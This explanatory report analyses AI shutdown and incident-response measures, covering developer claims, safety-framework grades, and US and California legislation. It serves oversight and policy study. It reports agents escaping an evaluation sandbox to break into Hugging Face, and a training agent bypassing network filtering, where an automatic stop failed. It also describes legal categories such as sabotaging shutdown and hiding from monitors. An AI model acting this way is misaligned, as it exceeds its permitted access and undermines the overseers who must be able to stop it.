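# Stated and Actual Capacity of AI Shutdown and Incident-Response Measures

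## What it means to stop an AI system, and to rate the means of stopping it

A shutdown measure is any means of halting or restricting an AI system, from ending one agent's session to withdrawing a model from all use. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as by running code or sending messages. Newspapers and politicians usually call a shutdown measure a "kill switch". Developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their day) state that they can stop a model or agent that misbehaves, and lawmakers increasingly want them to be able to. How well a measure works when needed is a separate question from whether a developer says it has one.

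To assess a company's claim that it can halt its agents, a reader needs to know which agents it covers, how fast they stop, and who has tested it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a November 2026 announcement, states that a central system halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This figure applies to OpenAI's research infrastructure. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company relies on separate systems for models that serve customers. The 35 seconds begin when the stop order arrives, and OpenAI gave no time for the period between the first sign of trouble and that order. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* points this out and adds that nobody outside the company has validated the numbers.

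### Where a frontier model runs

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. It produces output only once a program called an inference engine loads it onto processors, and any number of engines can load the same file at once. Some running copies serve customers, through the developer's own app and programming interface or through another company's cloud platform. The developer uses others internally for agents that write code for the staff, evaluation runs that measure what a new model can do, and training runs in which a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts its weights according to the results. At OpenAI, according to Diario TI, one research job may draw on several models in different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs. There may also be copies outside the company that other people downloaded or stole.

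Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says there is "no single plug to pull". The Indian Express (2026) adds that data centres have backup systems that save workloads in an outage, so cutting the power to a few machines need not end the work. But stopping a system in one building or data centre could be "trivially easy", according to Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, quoted in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*. Because developers may not own the building, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that they run large training jobs in specific data centres and set up a direct line to the cloud operator, who can then shut down the hardware at their request.

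An agent also includes a harness, the software that connects a model to files, accounts and tools and carries out the actions the model proposes. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a harness needs only 20 to 30 lines of code, can sit anywhere on the internet, and can switch to another company's model when its first supplier cuts it off. In his view, only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. This is a good argument against a universal switch, but it is weaker against a developer stopping its own agents, because their harnesses normally run on machines the developer controls and any supplier can refuse requests to its own models.

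OpenAI's Control Room stops research jobs by refusing their requests for model output. Each job obtains an identifier when it starts and sends it with every request. The engine checks whether the job is still authorised and rejects the request if it isn't. OpenAI put the check there because all research inference passes through a handful of code paths, whereas many teams write and constantly change their own job code. The underlying job may keep running after the stop, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes, but it can get no more model output through that system.

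### Levels of stopping

Stopping is a matter of degree. The levels below run roughly from narrow to broad.

| Level | What it halts | What may carry on | The way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a session | One agent's current run | Other sessions; instructions already sent | Start a new session |
| Revoke credentials | Use of the accounts, keys and tools that the credentials open | The agent itself; access it gained by other routes | Issue new credentials |
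| Cut network access | Traffic between the agent and other systems, or between the agent and its model | Processes on the isolated machines; code already running elsewhere | Reconnect |
| Throttle | Part of the volume of requests | The same activity at a lower rate | Lift the limit |
| Halt a class of workloads | For example, all training runs on one model | Other classes of work; customer service | Restart jobs one by one |
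| Withdraw a model | Access through every service that takes part | Other models; copies in other hands | Redeploy the model |
| Lock the weights | Any new loading of the file | Engines that have already loaded it; copies in other hands | Unlock the file |

Products and proposals divide this scale differently. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, Axios reports, lets an operator halt a request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on models in use, starts higher up the scale, with limits on the request rate, and goes on to suspending a customer, retiring a model version and terminating the whole platform. It credits four vendors with partial versions, but much of its supporting evidence is ordinary product retirement. Amazon's cloud service and OpenAI both document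 advance notice to customers before a model is withdrawn, and a procedure that allows time to migrate is poor evidence that a vendor can stop a model in an emergency.

Stopping an agent at any of these levels does not undo what it has already done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and the business has to find out whether the money has moved. The same article reports August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, so emergency controls may have to cut network access and the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models. The agency also advises organisations to keep agents, supporting infrastructure and inference services apart where possible, according to Infosecurity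 Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. This separation gives operators a link to cut. A stop's completeness is the share of running copies, queued tasks, credentials and side effects it reaches, and even a very fast stop can be quite incomplete.

A pause or restriction may cover only part of a company's work, and work can move to the parts it doesn't cover. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its summer pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models "did not halt all research". In August, the company restricted Astra, a model it suspected of having critical hacking ability, to higher-security environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the processors allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while the allotment to other classes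 rose by 17.2%. That increase offset about 85% of the decline, so the restriction on Astra, though real, did not amount to a general slowdown.

Every level in the table is technically reversible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks, used the failures it had seen to build new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. Reversibility lets responders act on weak evidence, because a false alarm loses them only some hours of work. A reversible stop can still be disruptive. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that business workflows could break overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable.

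*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's safety framework that reserves deletion, along with full removal from the market, for use "as a last resort". Even deletion reaches only the copies that the developer holds. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* points out that once a model's weights have been published or leaked, the developer in effect cannot decommission the systems that other people build with them. Whoever runs such a copy can still end its sessions or unplug the machine, but the developer cannot, and may not know that the copy exists.

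### The response chain and incident response

A stop at any of these levels depends on a response chain of five steps. A monitor or a person detects a sign of trouble, someone recognises it as a real problem, someone with the authority to do so decides on a stop, the measure acts, and someone confirms that the agent has stopped. In September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI exploited weak network filtering to query an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI, a monitor raised the alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, staff were confused about whether to end the run, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. A 35-second mechanism would have made almost no difference unless the decision had also come sooner, because it shortens only the fourth step. The last step is easy to skip, and Homeland Security News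 Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends drills in which an organisation checks that an agent ordered to stop can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything.

The chain is part of incident response, the routine that security teams follow when something goes wrong. In triage, they sort alerts by urgency and credibility, which covers much of recognising and deciding. In containment, they keep the harm from spreading, and shutdown measures belong mainly to this stage. In notification, they tell the people affected and, where the law requires it, the authorities. In recovery, they restore service and repair what they can.

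In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) applies a similar sequence to catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Containment first arrests the incident. "Threat neutralization" then removes its cause before anyone relaxes containment, because an agent that has left a dormant copy on another device could otherwise start again. He argues that different incidents need different kinds of stop. For accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow, he wants automatic circuit breakers that reset quickly, like stock-exchange trading halts. Against a system that works to evade control, he wants deliberate escalation, up to shutting down power grids. A circuit breaker can be rated by how many seconds it takes to trip, but the speed of an escalation depends largely on how long officials take to authorise each step rather than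 on the equipment.

Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, although nearly all the delay in the September episode came before anyone carried out the stop. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, had already found no clear thresholds for when an incident of this kind should trigger an emergency response. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it expects its own responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

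### Rated and effective capacity

A backup generator's nameplate lists its output, which the manufacturer determines for a set air temperature, altitude and fuel. On a hot afternoon, with a clogged filter and years-old fuel, the same generator delivers less, and with a flat battery it may not start at all. The rating can be accurate for the conditions it assumes, but a hospital planning for a blackout also needs to know how much power the generator would deliver under actual conditions.

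A shutdown measure also has a rated capacity and an effective capacity. Its rated capacity is what a developer or regulator says it can stop, and how fast, how reliably and under which conditions. Its effective capacity is what it achieves under the conditions present when somebody needs it. These terms come from engineering, and most writing on AI does not use them. A degraded condition is any circumstance that makes the measure perform below its rating, such as absent staff, a flood of alerts or a control system that an intruder has compromised.

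Control Room is rated to stop research jobs within 35 seconds of the order. The rating also covers one degraded condition: if the service itself goes down, the engines reject every request until it returns. The effective time could be shorter, since 35 seconds is an upper limit that comes from a layer of temporarily stored authorisations. Effective capacity could also be worse than the rating if someone launches an engine that bypasses the system, by accident or on purpose. OpenAI runs continuous sweeps for such engines. CIOL observes that the company has released no independent results under different operating conditions and no count of how often it has used the system to end a job. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the effective capacity is high or low.

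Having no measure at all can look like a gap between rated and effective capacity, but it is a separate failure. *The Law of Stop*, a paper by the legal scholar Oren Perez summarised in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, examined 1,213 AI incidents and found that roughly 80% had no usable stop. In four out of five of those, the missing element was legal, not technical. These incidents don't show a gap between rated and effective capacity, because there was no usable stop to rate. The distinction is harder to draw when the problem is authority. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer may press the button when AI sits inside business software. If neither has the right to, the business has no measure, even if engineers have built a working switch. The measure does exist if one of them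 has the right but takes two hours to answer the telephone, though its effective capacity is poor.

A company may also have a working measure and choose not to use it. It may leave a system running because customers depend on it, or because it judges the risk tolerable, much as a hospital might sit out a short power cut without starting its generator. The decision may be a bad one, but it doesn't show whether the measure works. In practice, refusal and delay can be hard to tell apart. The confused staff in the September episode had not decided whether to stop the run. Deciding is part of the response chain, so those hours count against effective capacity. It would have been a refusal if someone with authority had understood what the agent was doing and let it continue. Outsiders can tell the two apart only with a record of who knew what, and when.

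## What developers say their measures can do

A developer can make five kinds of claim about a shutdown measure: that it exists, what it covers, how fast it works, how reliably it works, and under which conditions all of this holds. A reader needs all five to know the measure's rated capacity. Developers readily claim that a measure exists and sometimes describe its coverage. They give response times less often, and most of those come from OpenAI. Even OpenAI's fairly detailed accounts don't say how often a measure fails when staff try to use it.

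### OpenAI's claims before and after July 2026

OpenAI says it can quickly roll back a model worldwide, meaning replace it with an earlier version, and can restrict what a model may do, for instance by limiting its tools. It made these claims in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale technological risks. Its one example of real use was from 2025, when it rolled back an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. A successful use is better evidence than an assertion alone, but OpenAI did not say how long the rollback took, and the case did not involve a model that tried to obstruct its own replacement.

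In the same survey, OpenAI wrote that a monitoring model reviews all its "standard internal coding agent deployments", including the agents' chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were not coding assistants for staff. In its August technical report on the intrusion, OpenAI acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on coding use rather than research workloads. The survey answer may have been accurate, but it did not cover every agent inside the company.

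The conditions under which a measure is tested also matter. After the intrusion, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the hacking test, and found that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. The July agents had neither, because OpenAI had removed safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The 100-fold figure describes prevention, not stopping, but a stop time measured in customer products can also mislead if the incident starts in a research cluster.

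### Two periods of 30 minutes

OpenAI's August report sets two time targets for research work. Automated monitors examine models' reasoning and tool use for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, trigger an urgent automated call to the staff on duty at any hour. Those staff may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

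The whole delay then has four parts:

time to stop = time until the activity surfaces + up to 30 minutes to notify + up to 30 minutes to decide + time to carry out the pause

If both targets are met, the decision to pause comes at most 60 minutes after the activity surfaces. OpenAI's August report gave no figure for how long a pause takes to carry out. Adding Control Room's later figure of 35 seconds brings the maximum for a research job to just over an hour. Confirming that the agent has stopped would take more time.

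The time before an incident is detected has no upper limit and can be much longer than the rest of the response. In the July incident, the agents reached the public internet on the 8th, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on the 19th. The company believes its new monitoring would have paged staff much sooner, but it has not given a general detection time.

Both 30-minute targets are also goals, and OpenAI gave no success rate for either. The pause rule applies only when an alert is serious enough for a page, so a less severe alert may reach someone within 30 minutes and then wait. In one early example, the September training run, human review of the alert began well within the notification goal. But if the alert was severe enough for a page, staff should have paused the run about two hours before someone ended it.

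One real strength of the pause rule is that doubt counts in favour of stopping, so responders don't have to prove that an agent is dangerous before they act. How much this helps depends on what they count as a false alert. On 27 June, a security tool at OpenAI correctly reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Read literally, the new rule would have required a pause, because the alert was accurate. But a responder who called the alert false because "it's only the evaluation" would still have let the run continue.

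### In place and under development

OpenAI listed its remedies under the label "Changes made", although several of them were unfinished when the report came out.

| Element | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitors that notify staff | In use; OpenAI was still extending them towards all workloads in which a model has tools |
| Round-the-clock page for the most severe alerts | In use |
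| Responders' option to end an experiment | In use |
| Pause unless staff show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | An expectation of staff |
| Halting evaluations across the company by workload, agent or task type | Under development |
| Ending an evaluation when nobody answers the page | Under development |
| Severity levels that trigger escalation | Under development |
| Rules on who may pause, isolate or restore a system | Planned, as part of a new protocol |

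With these items unfinished, the 60-minute figure assumed that someone was awake and responding, because in August an unanswered page did not lead to automatic termination. It also assumed that this person knew whether they were allowed to act. OpenAI promised to clarify who decides whether to pause or terminate activity, but the confusion over the September run suggests that the company either had not yet settled this or had not made it clear to the people on duty.

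On 2 September, OpenAI told US House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company aims for graduated responses to misaligned behaviour, with fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases as the end goal. Neither article gives a completion date. OpenAI did not include a log of the July attack with its letter, so the lawmakers had no raw record of how its existing measures had performed. Casar called the company's unwillingness to supply the requested information "deeply concerning".

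An automatic stop failed in the September episode, so some kind of automatic stop was running later that month. Control Room followed in November. It still needs an order, so it is not autonomous shutdown by itself.

### What other developers state

The Future of Life Institute asked companies about five elements of emergency response:

- the ability to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours
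- the ability to restrict a model's functions quickly and worldwide
- at least one full live drill or simulation in the past 12 months
- a written plan with a threshold for triggering it, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster
- a 24-hour line to government agencies for specific risks, such as biological or cyber threats

To claim the rollback or the restriction, a company also had to have tested it successfully in the past year, with internal deployments included. Each claim combines requirements for speed, coverage and testing, so a company that meets most of them may still be unable to make the claim truthfully.

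The table shows the answers alongside each company's description of its safety framework, the document explaining how the company will manage severe risks. The last column gives the institute panel's grade for safety frameworks.

| Company | Answer on emergency response | Own account of its framework | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Other", with a description of rollback and incident plans | Published, implementation in progress | C+ |
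| Anthropic | "Other", with links to its policies | Published, substantially implemented | B− |
| Google DeepMind | None printed | Published, fully implemented | C |
| Meta | None printed | Published, substantially implemented | C− |
| xAI | Did not return the survey | Did not return the survey | D |
| Z.ai | Claimed all five elements | No official framework published | D− |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, claims the most complete set of measures but has published the least evidence for them. It had already claimed the 12-hour rollback, the quick restriction of functions, the live drill and the written plan in 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) noted that the company had disclosed no formal or public plan. Ticking a box in a survey is easy, and without the drill's date, its scenario and the time from order to stop, outsiders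 can't tell whether the drill was a demanding exercise or only a discussion.

OpenAI may have all five elements even though it chose "Other", but its answer is less specific than the institute's question. It wrote "rapidly" where the question specified 12 hours, and mentioned response leads and on-call rotations where the question specified a named commander and a 24-hour roster. Its answer does not mention a live drill.

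Anthropic referred the institute to its Responsible Scaling Policy (its safety framework), a separate compliance framework from February 2026 and its transparency pages. In an earlier version of that policy, Anthropic promised exercises to check that it was ready for incidents. It did not mention any such exercise in its survey answer, although the survey asked about live drills.

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it has put into operation every policy, process and technical safeguard that its Frontier Safety Framework requires for the risks it has detected. The company also aims to inform governments if a model reaches a capability level that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found it unclear which body inside the company can decide to halt a deployment independently of the executives. It also objects that OpenAI's leadership can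 override the internal group that advises on safety.

The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with adding provisions on loss of control and describing its risks in more detail. It is more critical of xAI, where it found no procedure linking a crossed risk threshold to a deployment decision, without which a threshold does not help anyone decide when to stop.

These frameworks contain fairly little about emergency stops, partly because companies wrote them for another purpose. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such documents at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. The policies centre on capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help someone develop biological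 weapons, and include conditions for halting plans to deploy a model. A company that can cancel a launch by a decision at a meeting may still lack the working equipment and on-duty staff needed to halt a model that is already running.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework proposed automated monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning once the model might be able to undermine human control. It did not settle how to handle models that can reason beyond the monitor's reach, leaving that to further research. The Future of Life Institute classed this as an early sketch of a control plan and found no public control plan from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or xAI. OpenAI's framework listed possible safeguards, including human approval of agents' actions and a log that nobody can edit, but only as illustrations. The monitor and the log would help people notice a problem, and required approval could block an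 action before it happens. As the institute summarised them, none of these documents gave a time for ending a run.

Pledges to pause concern a company's willingness to stop rather than its technical means of doing so. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they approach a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute traces Anthropic's change to version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A shutdown switch offers little protection if the company that controls it has promised to use it only when competitors do the same.

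### How outsiders grade the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve published frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt established practice from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations and reasoning. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the leading practices of all its peers would score only 51%.

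The marks are low partly because companies are held to the standard of nuclear operators, who have had decades to develop their procedures. The marks, including Anthropic's 34%, assess what companies have committed to in writing, not their chance of stopping a model. A developer could therefore score badly despite having excellent unpublished procedures, or score well on promises its staff ignore.

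An earlier grading, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), scored companies on a more relevant criterion, whether they had defined escalation procedures for incidents. Anthropic and xAI each received 75%, OpenAI 50%, Meta 10% and Google DeepMind 0%. A good mark for one written procedure does not guarantee good risk governance overall. xAI received 23% for risk governance as a whole in the same grading, and a year later the institute could not find a link between the company's thresholds and its deployment decisions. OpenAI's mark is consistent with its admission in August 2026 that it was still working out which behaviours require escalation.

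For the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded each domain from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Grades were lower in the domain that includes internal monitoring and control, where Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

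These grades are expert judgements that outsiders cannot recompute, because the reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Developers also earn credit on some indicators for policy positions, such as endorsing a public statement on superintelligence, but not on the safety framework indicators. The reviewers' specific criticisms are more useful than the letter grades. They found that even the more complete frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

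The companies' survey answers, which serve as their reply, don't necessarily contradict the grades. Google DeepMind may well have implemented everything in its framework and still deserve a C if the framework requires too little. OpenAI received a slightly better grade for a framework that it described as only partly implemented. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, five weeks before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, so the grades don't reflect the intrusion or the 30-minute rules that followed it.

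## What laws and regulators require

Developers decide what to disclose about their shutdown measures unless a law requires more. Laws and proposals differ in which of four things they require: a shutdown mechanism, a statement from the developer of how well it performs, testing, and a check by someone outside the company. No law in the table below imposes all four requirements on frontier developers.

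The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, is the most direct attempt to require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. California and New York have passed laws that centre on published safety plans and incident reports. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop function in AI systems for certain sensitive uses and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic build.

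| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Must a stop exist? | Must the developer state its performance? | Must anyone test it? | Does an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Bill; in committee in late August | Yes | No | No | Only after an emergency order |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Bill; introduced in September | Left to future standards | Left to future standards | Left to future standards | Left to future standards |
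| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | No stop time | No specific test of the stop | Yes, a yearly audit of compliance |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | No | No | No | The state receives incident reports |
| Expert recommendations (California) | Not binding | Yes | No stop time in the official summary | Yes, by demonstration | Yes, licensed verifiers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | No | No | The state receives incident reports |
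| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest | Yes, in high-risk systems | No stop time | Only as part of general testing | Rarely before sale |
| AI Act, Articles 55 and 93 (EU) | In force | No, but the Commission can demand withdrawal | No | Tests of the model, not of the stop | The Commission can evaluate the model |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026. PolicyRisk's legislative tracker entry, *AI Kill Switch Act*, still showed it in committee five weeks later. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

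The bill covers a company only if it operates a sufficiently large AI system, offers the system to others through a programming interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. A system is large enough if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which users download and run themselves, according to his office.

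It is less clear whether the bill covers unreleased models. The conditions on revenue and outside access refer to "such technology", which could mean one model or all of the company's large systems. This matters because both the July intrusion and the September training episode began inside OpenAI.

A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop a system's inference
- terminate users' access to it
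- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky
- shut the system down

The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), lists throttling among the required abilities. The bill itself requires only that the Secretary consider throttling when writing the detailed rules, along with other measures such as disabling a single capability and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. A future Secretary could make these graduated measures compulsory or leave them out. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure.

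The bill does not set a maximum stop time or require a test, so a developer could comply with a shutdown switch it has never tested. Within 180 days, the Department of Homeland Security would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. The department could also subpoena documents and investigate a company before any emergency, but it would not have to.

The bill also doesn't count a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This gives companies a reason to repair the faults they find. But a company that never tests its switch may first discover a defect when the government orders a shutdown. Read literally, the clause could excuse even that failure if the company repaired the defect within 30 days.

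### When the government could order a stop

Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could require up to a full shutdown. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the department would have no direct access to developers' servers, so the company would carry out any shutdown itself. The order's effectiveness would thus depend on the company's equipment and staff.

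Such a power would give the government a purpose-made alternative to the export law that the Commerce Department used in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But the Secretary could use it only after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
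- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only one of these requires actual deaths or damage, so the government could step in fairly early against a model that hides from its monitors. But all four exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people probe a system for weaknesses. Lieu and Moran cite the July intrusion as a problem that their bill addresses, yet OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers the intrusion because it began in an evaluation. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court might have to settle the question. The copy of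 the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, six days before OpenAI detected the suspicious activity, so its drafters probably did not have the incident in mind.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Unless someone else alerts the department, an order to stop could come two weeks after the company's own staff knew of the danger. The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary's decision or for the stop itself. It requires the company to preserve the weights and records, notify users and confirm that it has carried out the order "as soon as practicable".

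This confirmation triggers the only outside check the bill requires, in which the department must verify compliance through an audit, system data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This is stronger than accepting the company's word, but it comes too late to reveal a defective switch before anyone needs it.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The public might learn little about how well a stop had worked, because the bill exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. Congress would receive a report on the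 incident and on each action the Secretary had ordered.

### Standards for agents and a voluntary accord

The Stop Rogue AI Act is aimed at organisations that have agents in their networks, whether or not they developed the agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 3 September that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, were introducing it that day, but *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, gives the date as 9 September.

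The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish standards and guidance on discovering, verifying, monitoring and controlling agents. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* reports that Gottheimer wants organisations to be able to find every agent on their network and cut off its access as soon as something looks wrong. Employees can start agents without telling anyone, and software from other companies can contain them, so a hospital may not have a complete list of its agents. Without one, it can't be sure that a stop has reached them all.

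The Stop Rogue AI Act deals with completeness, which H.R. 9917 largely leaves out. Its effect would depend on what NIST writes and who has to follow it. NIST is not an enforcement agency, and an organisation could adopt its guidance without measuring how many agents a stop reaches.

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Auditors could in principle examine a company's shutdown measures, but the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that failed would face no penalty under it.

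### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. A full shutdown meant halting both training and use of a model, including modified versions under the developer's control. The bill also provided for yearly independent audits of compliance, but it set no time limit for "promptly", so auditors would have had to judge whether a shutdown was fast enough.

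Its successor, SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, 2025), dropped the shutdown duty. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and must report such incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties, and the law exempts the incident reports from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature. Outsiders may therefore have only a developer's published procedure as evidence, even after an incident has shown how it performs.

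On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials and outside experts to study stronger rules. The order did not oblige companies to install anything. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the experts were to consider whether an emergency shutoff for frontier models was technically feasible and would work. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that an independent organisation would check "on an ongoing basis" that the shutoff works. Repeated checks matter because a developer's infrastructure keeps changing, so a switch that reached every inference engine in January may miss some by June.

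The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in mid-November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, a specialist in AI law and regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The report proposes that the state set baseline standards and that independent organisations test companies against them throughout training, development and deployment.

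The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes "verified risk-containment protocols" that companies would have to develop. Verifying a protocol could mean only reading it, but CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down models in an emergency. This goes further than H.R. 9917, under which a company only needs to have that ability. What this proves would depend on the demonstration. Stopping one idle model on a weekday morning, with the developer's best engineers watching, would show that the switch works, but not that the night shift can halt hundreds of agents during an attack.

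The proposed state power also differs from the federal one in when officials could use it. California could order a halt before an incident, on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu report, adds that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it. After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance. CalMatters presents the power as a backstop for when companies refuse to act. It would help less when a company is willing to stop its model but unable to do so.

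None of this is law yet. California legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". Finding qualified verifiers will also take time. SB 813, a law from September 2026, lets independent organisations seek state recognition to assess AI systems, but under Newsom's order the application criteria are not due until May 2027. Key work on a separate register of AI auditors, under another law, AB 1405, is due in December 2027.

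New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but not to demonstrate that they can stop a model. Its main difference in this area is a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

### The European Union

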